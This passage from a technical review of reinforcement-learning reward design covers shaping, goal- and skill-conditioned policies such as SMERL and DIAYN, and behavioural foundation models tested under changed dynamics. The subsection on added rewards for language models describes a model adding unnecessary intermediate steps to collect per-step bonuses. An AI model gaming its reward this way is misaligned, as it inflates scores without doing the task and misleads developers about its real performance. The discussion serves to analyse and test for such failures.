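The row for sparse rewards gives a comparison that hardware studies usually lack. With a sparse reward, the hand and the four-legged robot learned little or nothing useful. For the humanoid, the reward mattered less than the actions, the observations or the rule for ending episodes. Shaping did not always help. The hand's score rose to 141,155 when it trained towards a single goal instead of a variety of goals.

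These choices also depend on one another. Park, Margolis and Agrawal used Eureka with GPT-4 to redesign parts of the four-legged robot's environment. Eureka matched the human design when it redesigned only the reward, the observations or the actions, scoring between 0.967 and 0.986 against 0.973. When it designed the reward and the observations together, the score fell to 0.196. The reward and the actions together scored 0.536, and GPT-4 produced no working code when it had to design all three. Newer language models may well do better. But the result is a reason to be cautious about blaming a failed policy on its reward, since a reward that works with one set of observations may fail with another.

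This evidence supports the view that environment design is a large part of the work and that the reward is only one of several parts that can go wrong. All the tests took place in simulation, so they do not measure how any of these choices affects transfer to a real robot.

### Added rewards for language models

Language models can design rewards, and they can also be trained on them. A developer training one to solve maths problems might give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and add a penalty for length, a bonus for following a format or a bonus for each intermediate step that a checker approves. These added terms can cause the same problems as in robots, and the same tests can tell those problems apart.

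Suppose a language model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus 0.1 for every thousand tokens (word fragments) it produces. Suppose also that a thousand extra tokens of reasoning raise its accuracy from 95 to 97 percent on easy problems and from 40 to 70 percent on hard ones. The extra reasoning then adds an average of 0.02 to the reward on easy problems, which is less than the 0.1 penalty, and 0.30 on hard ones. A model trained only on easy problems will learn to stop early. If the developer then stops training it and gives it hard problems, it may stop early there too. Only the policy is brittle, because retraining on hard problems with the same reward would encourage longer reasoning. Training on a mix of easy and hard problems could prevent the failure, much as domain randomization does for a robot.

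If the extra tokens raised accuracy on hard problems only from 40 to 48 percent, the penalty would outweigh the gain even after retraining. Short, less accurate answers would then earn a higher reward, which is a fault only if the developer values accuracy more than the penalty implies.

Bonuses for intermediate steps can lead a language model to add unnecessary steps, much as the cyclist rode in circles to collect its bonus repeatedly. At 0.05 per approved step, 30 unnecessary steps earn 1.5, more than the correct answer earns. A format bonus is easier to keep harmless because the model can collect it only once per answer. However, the model can still keep using the rewarded format when its answers go to a new tool that expects a different one, which causes errors.

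A developer could test whether an added reward term makes a language model or its reward brittle by training two copies of the model, one with the term and one without. The developer would then run frozen-policy and retraining tests on both, using new tasks, tools or prompts.

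## Policies conditioned on a goal or a skill as the alternative

Bhagat and colleagues recommend replacing reward shaping with policies that take a goal or a learned skill as an extra input. Changing that input can change the agent's behaviour without delay. Whether this also helps when the environment changes depends on what the agent has already learned to do.

### How an extra input changes the next action

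An ordinary policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g, usually a state the agent should reach. A skill-conditioned policy, π(a | s, z), takes a code z that selects one of several learned behaviours. The code can be a number from 1 to 5, with training determining which behaviour each number selects.

Suppose an agent in the five-cell corridor has learned to reach either end, and g is the end it should go to. In the middle cell, it moves down if g is the bottom and up if g is the top. If someone changes g while the agent is in that cell, its next move changes, although the policy stays the same. An agent with an ordinary policy would first have to find the reward at the other end and revise its value estimates.

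Conditioning the policy on a goal avoids the delay when the goal changes, but the agent has to practise each goal beforehand. A mining robot that has practised driving to ten shafts can switch between them immediately. It may or may not reach an eleventh that it hasn't practised.

A policy conditioned on a goal can still fail when the environment changes. If someone swaps the effects of "up" and "down", an agent told to go to the bottom ends up at the top. Changing the goal still changes the agent's behaviour immediately, but the behaviour is now wrong. In this case, a user can get the agent to the bottom by telling it to go to the top, because it then chooses "up", which now moves it down. A user who tries both goals will discover this within two episodes, with no further training.

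Trying both inputs doesn't help if the swap affects only the middle cell. Starting from that cell, an agent told to go to the bottom chooses "down", moves up, chooses "down" again and returns to the middle. An agent told to go to the top goes back and forth between the middle and the cell below. Neither ever reaches an end, although a retrained agent would reach the goal in two moves. To cope with a change without retraining, an agent needs a stored behaviour that still works and a way to select it.

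### Learning from goals the agent missed

Goal-conditioned agents typically train on a sparse reward for reaching the goal, as Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, point out. Hindsight Experience Replay, the method Andrychowicz and colleagues used on the bit-flipping puzzle, lets the agent learn from attempts that miss the goal:

1. The agent tries to reach a goal g and stores each move as (s, a, s′, g).
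2. The algorithm copies some of these moves and replaces g with a state that the agent actually reached later in the episode.
3. It recomputes the reward of each copied move for the new goal.
4. A learning algorithm that can use old data, such as Q-learning, trains on both versions.

Suppose an agent should reach state 10 of a chain but gets only as far as state 4. All its rewards are 0, so it learns nothing from the episode. If the algorithm then changes the episode's goal to state 4, the last move earns a reward, and the agent learns something about reaching state 4. The substitution is valid because the dynamics don't depend on the goal. Stepping forward from state 3 leads to state 4 whatever the agent was trying to reach.

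An agent trained with relabelling still learns from rewards, though it has more of them to learn from. A designer can also train a goal-conditioned policy on a dense reward, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did in some of their comparisons, so conditioning and shaping can be used together.

Relabelling does not correct for a change in dynamics either. A program can recompute the reward of a stored move, but the recorded next state still comes from the old dynamics. If someone locks a door, the agent will keep learning from old moves through the doorway that the route is open, until new experience replaces them.

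### A reward for distinguishable skills

An agent also needs a reward to learn skills. In DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", the algorithm draws a code z at random for each episode. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the code from the states the agent visits. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, give the agent's reward as

r̃ = log q(z | s) − log p(z),

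where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct code, and p(z) is the probability of drawing that code. With five equally likely codes, p(z) is 0.2. The agent earns log 5, or about 1.61, in a state that gives its code away completely. It earns 0 where the discriminator can only guess, and less than 0 where the discriminator favours the wrong codes. It therefore learns to visit different states for different codes.

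DIAYN on its own does not train on the task's reward, and when Kumar and colleagues tried it, the resulting policies solved the task only occasionally. Bhagat and colleagues add r̃ to the task's reward, so their alternative to reward shaping also trains on an extra reward.

This extra reward is not potential-based, so it can distort the task as other repeated bonuses do. At γ = 0.99, waiting forever in a corner that reveals the code yields a discounted return of about 161, far more than reaching a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A time limit or a much smaller weight on r̃ would reduce the problem.

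### Several solutions to one task

Kumar and colleagues use skills to make agents more robust. They give the example of a person who remembers several paths through a forest. If the shortest path is blocked, the person can take another, but an agent that has learned only the shortest path will fail.

Their algorithm, SMERL, pays the diversity reward only for behaviour that already does the task well. It first trains an ordinary agent to estimate the best attainable return, R*. It then trains a skill-conditioned policy on

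r + αr̃ if the return is at least R* − ε, and on r alone otherwise.

The main experiments used an α of 10 and an ε of 10 percent of R*. At that weight, the diversity reward can reach 16 per step, while a simulated walking robot earned only about 4.5 per step from its task. The agent loses the whole diversity reward if its return falls below the threshold, so it has a strong incentive to vary its behaviour without neglecting the task.

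After the environment changes, the agent tries each of its skills for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. The policy's weights stay fixed, but this is not quite a frozen-policy test because the agent needs several trial episodes, with the task's reward measured in each.

The theory covers changes that meet two conditions. The best policy in the changed environment must earn a return within ε of the best return in the original environment, and it must lead to the same states in both environments. Blocking a forest path meets these conditions if another path is only slightly longer.

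The swapped corridor does not meet these conditions. Its best policy is now "up". That policy never reached the goal before the swap, so SMERL would not have rewarded it for being different. An agent that had practised going to both ends would cope, because its training included a behaviour that was useless for the original task. Requiring every skill to perform well therefore excludes some behaviours that a later change might make useful.

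The proof also assumes at least as many codes as near-optimal policies. An open grid has 70 equally short routes to a square four columns and four rows away. The robot experiments used five codes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee their results.

Kumar and colleagues trained three simulated robots, each in a single environment. Half-Cheetah, a running robot, had to reach a point 3 units ahead, while a two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper had to move at a target speed. The researchers then put an obstacle in a robot's way, briefly pushed one of its joints, or disabled some of its motors for up to 100 time steps.

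SMERL was at least as robust as an ordinary agent in all nine combinations of robot and environment change. In one comparison, the ordinary agent also had five codes and kept the best of five trials, so the two agents differed only in the diversity reward. Without that reward, the codes produced little variety. In a simple navigation task, nearly all the ordinary agent's routes followed the same straight line, whichever code it received.

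This comparison is close to the one needed to judge reward shaping. The extra reward made the policies more robust. The underlying rewards were also dense. The cheetah, for example, lost points at every step according to its distance from the target. The evidence is limited because the experiments used only three random seeds and SMERL's settings were chosen using one of the cheetah's obstacle tests.

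Adding the diversity reward at all times, without the threshold, worked less consistently than SMERL, although it did better when the walker's motors failed. Another agent, trained against an adversary that pushed it, handled pushes and motor failures better than an ordinary agent with one policy, but handled obstacles worse.

The results for individual skills show when it helps to have several to choose from. The table gives returns from one training run, and higher is better. The researchers varied the strength of the push, which is given in the simulator's units.

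| Robot and change | Best skill before the change | Same skill after it | Best of the five skills after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, push of 90 | 663.9 | 191.0 | 635.2 |
| Walker, push of 50 | 894.2 | 787.6 | 787.6 |
| Walker, push of 90 | 894.2 | 34.6 | 122.2 |
| Cheetah, push of 500 | −72.3 | −669.5 | −283.7 |
| Cheetah, push of 900 | −72.3 | −1,282.5 | −1,238.3 |
| Cheetah, obstacle 0.5 high | −72.3 | −68.5 | −68.5 |

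Switching skills restored almost all of the hopper's performance. It also helped the cheetah with a push of 500, where the skill that worked best had been the worst of the five before the change. With the strongest pushes, no skill still worked for the walker or the cheetah. A cheetah that stayed at its starting point for a whole episode would score about −1,500, so a score of −1,238.3 means it made little progress.

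In the remaining two rows, the best skill stayed the same, so being able to choose a skill made no difference. If SMERL did better than an ordinary agent in such cases, the benefit must have come from training on the diversity reward rather than from selecting a skill afterwards.

### Larger collections of behaviours

With only five skills, it is largely a matter of luck whether one of them suits a particular change. Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024), in *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, define a continuous range of skills by features of the robot's movement. For a two-legged robot, the code z = (0.1, 0.6) asks it to keep its first foot on the ground 10 percent of the time and its second foot 60 percent. The policy maximises

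(1 − λ)V(s, z) − λ · (distance between its average features and z),

where V is the expected return from the task. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It rises if the robot misses the requested skill by more than a set tolerance, and otherwise falls so that the task counts for more.

The penalty must use average features. At any moment a foot is either on the ground or off it, so a robot penalised at each step for its distance from (0.1, 0.6) does best by always standing on its second foot. In tests with this simpler penalty, the robot could perform only skills that kept each foot always or never on the ground. Participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made a similar mistake when they scored each state separately.

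Grillotti and colleagues describe reward design as laborious and "very brittle". Their method still needs a reward for the task, and a person has to choose the features that define a skill, so some of the manual work moves from designing the reward to choosing the features.

The stored skills were tested in changed environments without retraining. When a simulated humanoid lost all control of its left knee, its best skill still earned a return of more than 5,000. However, the method did not seem able to adapt to changes in gravity on a four-legged robot. A version that also learned a model of the environment did much better on that test, so the choice of features alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

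Another method, PPGA, stores many separate policies instead of one policy with an extra input. It did better than the skill-conditioned policy on the knee test and slightly better when the ground's friction changed. A varied set of behaviours can therefore help whether one network stores them all or each has its own.

A robot facing a wall may need several skills in sequence, much as the agent with the swapped middle cell needs to switch goals during an episode. A second policy, trained to choose among the skills in such cases, did significantly better with this method's skills than with those from other methods. Training it takes time, though, which brings back some of the delay.

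Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, ran similar tests with collections of policies that they call archives. They learned a reward from four demonstrations and used it to train many policies. Whenever an episode showed behaviour missing from the archive, they added a bonus of 2 to the reward at every step. They stopped giving the bonus for that behaviour once the archive contained it.

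The test environments had hurdles of different heights, a failing knee motor or altered friction. After each change, archives trained with the bonus did as well as or better than archives trained without it, so again an extra reward did not make the agents more brittle. The bonus also raised the average score of the humanoid's stored policies from 924 to 2,166 in the original environment, so any advantage after the changes may come from better policies as well as greater variety. Because both groups had archives, the comparison does not show how much an archive improves on a single policy.

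Finding the right policy can take many trials. Wan and colleagues call their test few-shot adaptation, but they evaluated every stored policy before choosing the best. Their humanoid archive had room for 2,500 policies and was 98 percent full, so trying each policy even once would take about 2,450 episodes. This is feasible in a simulator, but a real humanoid with a failed knee motor could fall many times before it found a gait that worked.

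### When the other key opens the door

Bhagat and colleagues compared skill selection with an added reward in a small grid world. At first, a red key opens the door to the goal. After 5 million steps, a blue key opens it instead. The agent keeps learning throughout. A separate neural network learns from the agent's observations to predict the distance to whichever key currently works. The experiment measures how quickly this network adapts after the change.

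The researchers run the network 30 times on the same observation, each time with some units randomly switched off, to find out where it needs more data. If the predictions vary a lot, the network is uncertain. In the skill-selection method, the agent has five DIAYN skills and tends to choose those associated with uncertain observations. In the added-reward method, the agent gets more reward for visiting places where the network is uncertain, and it receives a summary of those places as an extra input.

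Both methods add a reward and condition the policy on an input. The table shows how many steps the prediction network needed to adapt on the agent's own data, relative to plain training. A pass is one round of training on each batch of data.

| Method | 8 passes | 4 passes | 1 pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill selection | 0.45 | 0.78 | 1.14 |
| Added reward with an extra input | 1.02 | 0.63 | 1.03 |
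| DIAYN skills chosen at random | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Plain training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With eight passes, skill selection did best, and with four, the added reward did. With one pass, neither beat plain training. Bhagat and colleagues attribute the one-pass result to the network learning too little from each batch for better data to matter. That does not explain why the two methods switched order between eight passes and four.

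Even with eight passes, steering accounted for only part of the benefit. Randomly chosen skills already reduced the number of steps to 0.67 times that of plain training, so the diversity reward probably helped by itself. The advantage also shrank when the researchers measured the network on data from an agent that moved at random, where skill selection needed 0.95 times as many steps as plain training.

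These figures describe the prediction network, not how well the agent opened the door. When the keys changed, task performance dropped sharply for every method, including the one with skills, then recovered as the agents kept learning. The skill-based method chooses skills for the data they provide, so even if one skill happened to use the blue key, the method would not favour it for solving the task.

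In a preliminary test, the researchers measured task performance. They used the agent's own policy as the network that needed data, so the agent favoured skills associated with observations where its policy was uncertain. The method did not significantly improve on plain training or randomly chosen skills.

Researchers could test whether shaping makes policies fail when this grid world changes by training one agent with a bonus for picking up the red key and another without it. They would then change the keys and test both agents, first with their policies frozen and then with further training. Bhagat and colleagues did not include an agent with a hand-written shaping reward of this kind.

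### Reward weights as the input

A policy can also take the reward's settings as an input. Nauman and colleagues train a policy π(a | s, ψ), where ψ specifies how to combine the terms of the reward. The agent collects experience using the designer's usual settings and stores each term of the reward separately. For about half of the training updates, the algorithm recomputes the reward using other settings, such as weights between a quarter and four times the usual ones. The method resembles goal relabelling, except that it changes the reward's settings instead of the goal.

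If a policy takes the weights of its shaping terms as inputs, a designer can change a weight and see the effect in the agent's next action, without retraining. For example, an operator could lower a walking robot's penalty for vertical speed when it reaches the foot of the stairs. The robot would still need enough experience of climbing to get up them.

On three simulated tasks, Nauman and colleagues changed the objective given to trained conditioned policies by specifying a different running speed, standing height or penalty on large actions. These policies averaged 0.58 on the altered objectives, compared with 0.26 for ordinary policies. The conditioned policies scored lower as the objectives moved further from the usual one, because the training data contained less relevant behaviour.

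Policies that also acted on the altered objectives during training performed slightly better on them on average, but used three times as much experience. In a larger set of 23 tasks, conditioning on reward settings also improved performance on the usual objective by around 10 percent. There was no such improvement with a small network, possibly because it had too little capacity to learn values for so many rewards.

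Shaping therefore does not have to cause the delay that Bhagat and colleagues complain of. If designers know in advance which settings they may want to change, they can train a policy to respond to those changes immediately. The steering tests kept the dynamics the same, however, so they do not show whether these policies can cope with a slippery floor or a damaged leg.

### New tasks under new dynamics

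Behavioural foundation models can handle an even wider range of tasks. They learn from recorded experience without a task reward, and can then produce a policy for a new reward without further training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as solving any task "in the environment", so an agent that achieves this may still fail when the environment changes.

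Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, tested this on a well-known model of this type, the forward-backward model, or FB. It estimates the successor measure, M(s, a, s′), which is the discounted time an agent will spend in state s′ after taking action a in state s. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ r(s′)M(s, a, s′),

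summed over all states s′. FB stores these estimates for many policies, each with its own code z, and calculates the code for a new task from its reward.

A new reward can therefore change the agent's action immediately, but M still depends on the old dynamics. At junction A with γ = 0.9, for example, M gives the goal a value of 0.9 for going left and 0 for going right. If someone then swaps the exits, an agent asked to reach the goal still goes left, into the dead end, and an agent asked to reach the dead end goes right, towards the goal. The stored reward in Fu and colleagues' theory also fails because it depends on the old dynamics.

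Training on both layouts does not solve the problem if the agent cannot tell them apart. With equal amounts of data from each, both exits have an average value of 0.45 for reaching the goal, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them. Bobrin and colleagues call this interference. Domain randomization avoids the problem when one behaviour suits every environment, as the careful gait did on both kinds of floor, but no single exit suits both versions of the junction.

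The models trained on data from several versions of each environment and were tested on both familiar and new versions. In the first task, a point mass had to reach a goal in a randomly generated maze. In the second, the four-legged ant had to walk forwards in wind from different directions. The third was a simulated manipulation task with varying friction. Higher scores are better.

| Method | Maze, familiar / new | Ant in wind, familiar / new | Friction, familiar / new |
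|---|---|---|---|
| FB | 0.20 / 0.10 | 390 / 250 | 0.40 / 0.20 |
| FB with a label for the environment | 0.92 / 0.08 | 780 / 50 | 0.95 / 0.00 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.88 / 0.55 | 740 / 640 | 0.70 / 0.55 |

FB did poorly even in familiar environments, as the interference argument predicts. In the maze it did no better than moving at random. Adding a label for the environment fixed this and gave the highest scores in familiar environments. In new environments, though, the agents with labels did worse than plain FB on all three tasks, because the policy had learned what to do for each label and a new environment had no label from training.

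Rotation-FB, the researchers' own method, infers the environment's properties from experience. Before starting the task, the agent moves at random for about one episode. A neural network summarises these moves as a vector, which the policy takes as input alongside the code for the task. Training also keeps policy codes for different environments apart, which reduces the interference. The five recent observations that Wu and colleagues gave their walking robot could serve a similar purpose.

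In the ant task, the summary vectors formed a circle that matched the wind direction, including four directions absent from training. In the friction task, the training coefficients ranged from 0.4 to 1.0 and the new ones from 0.1 to 0.3. Rotation-FB still performed fairly well outside the training range, where its score fell only from 0.70 to 0.55.

The method still depends on varied training data. A simpler version, which does not separate the policy codes, improved rapidly as the number of training layouts grew to 25, then gained little. It also did poorly when it had fewer than the 100 random steps of a full episode to summarise. Unlike SMERL's trials, these steps do not require measuring the task's reward. But Bobrin and colleagues warn that random movement may not be enough in more complex environments. In a large building, for example, an agent could spend all 100 steps in one room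 and learn nothing about a locked door elsewhere.
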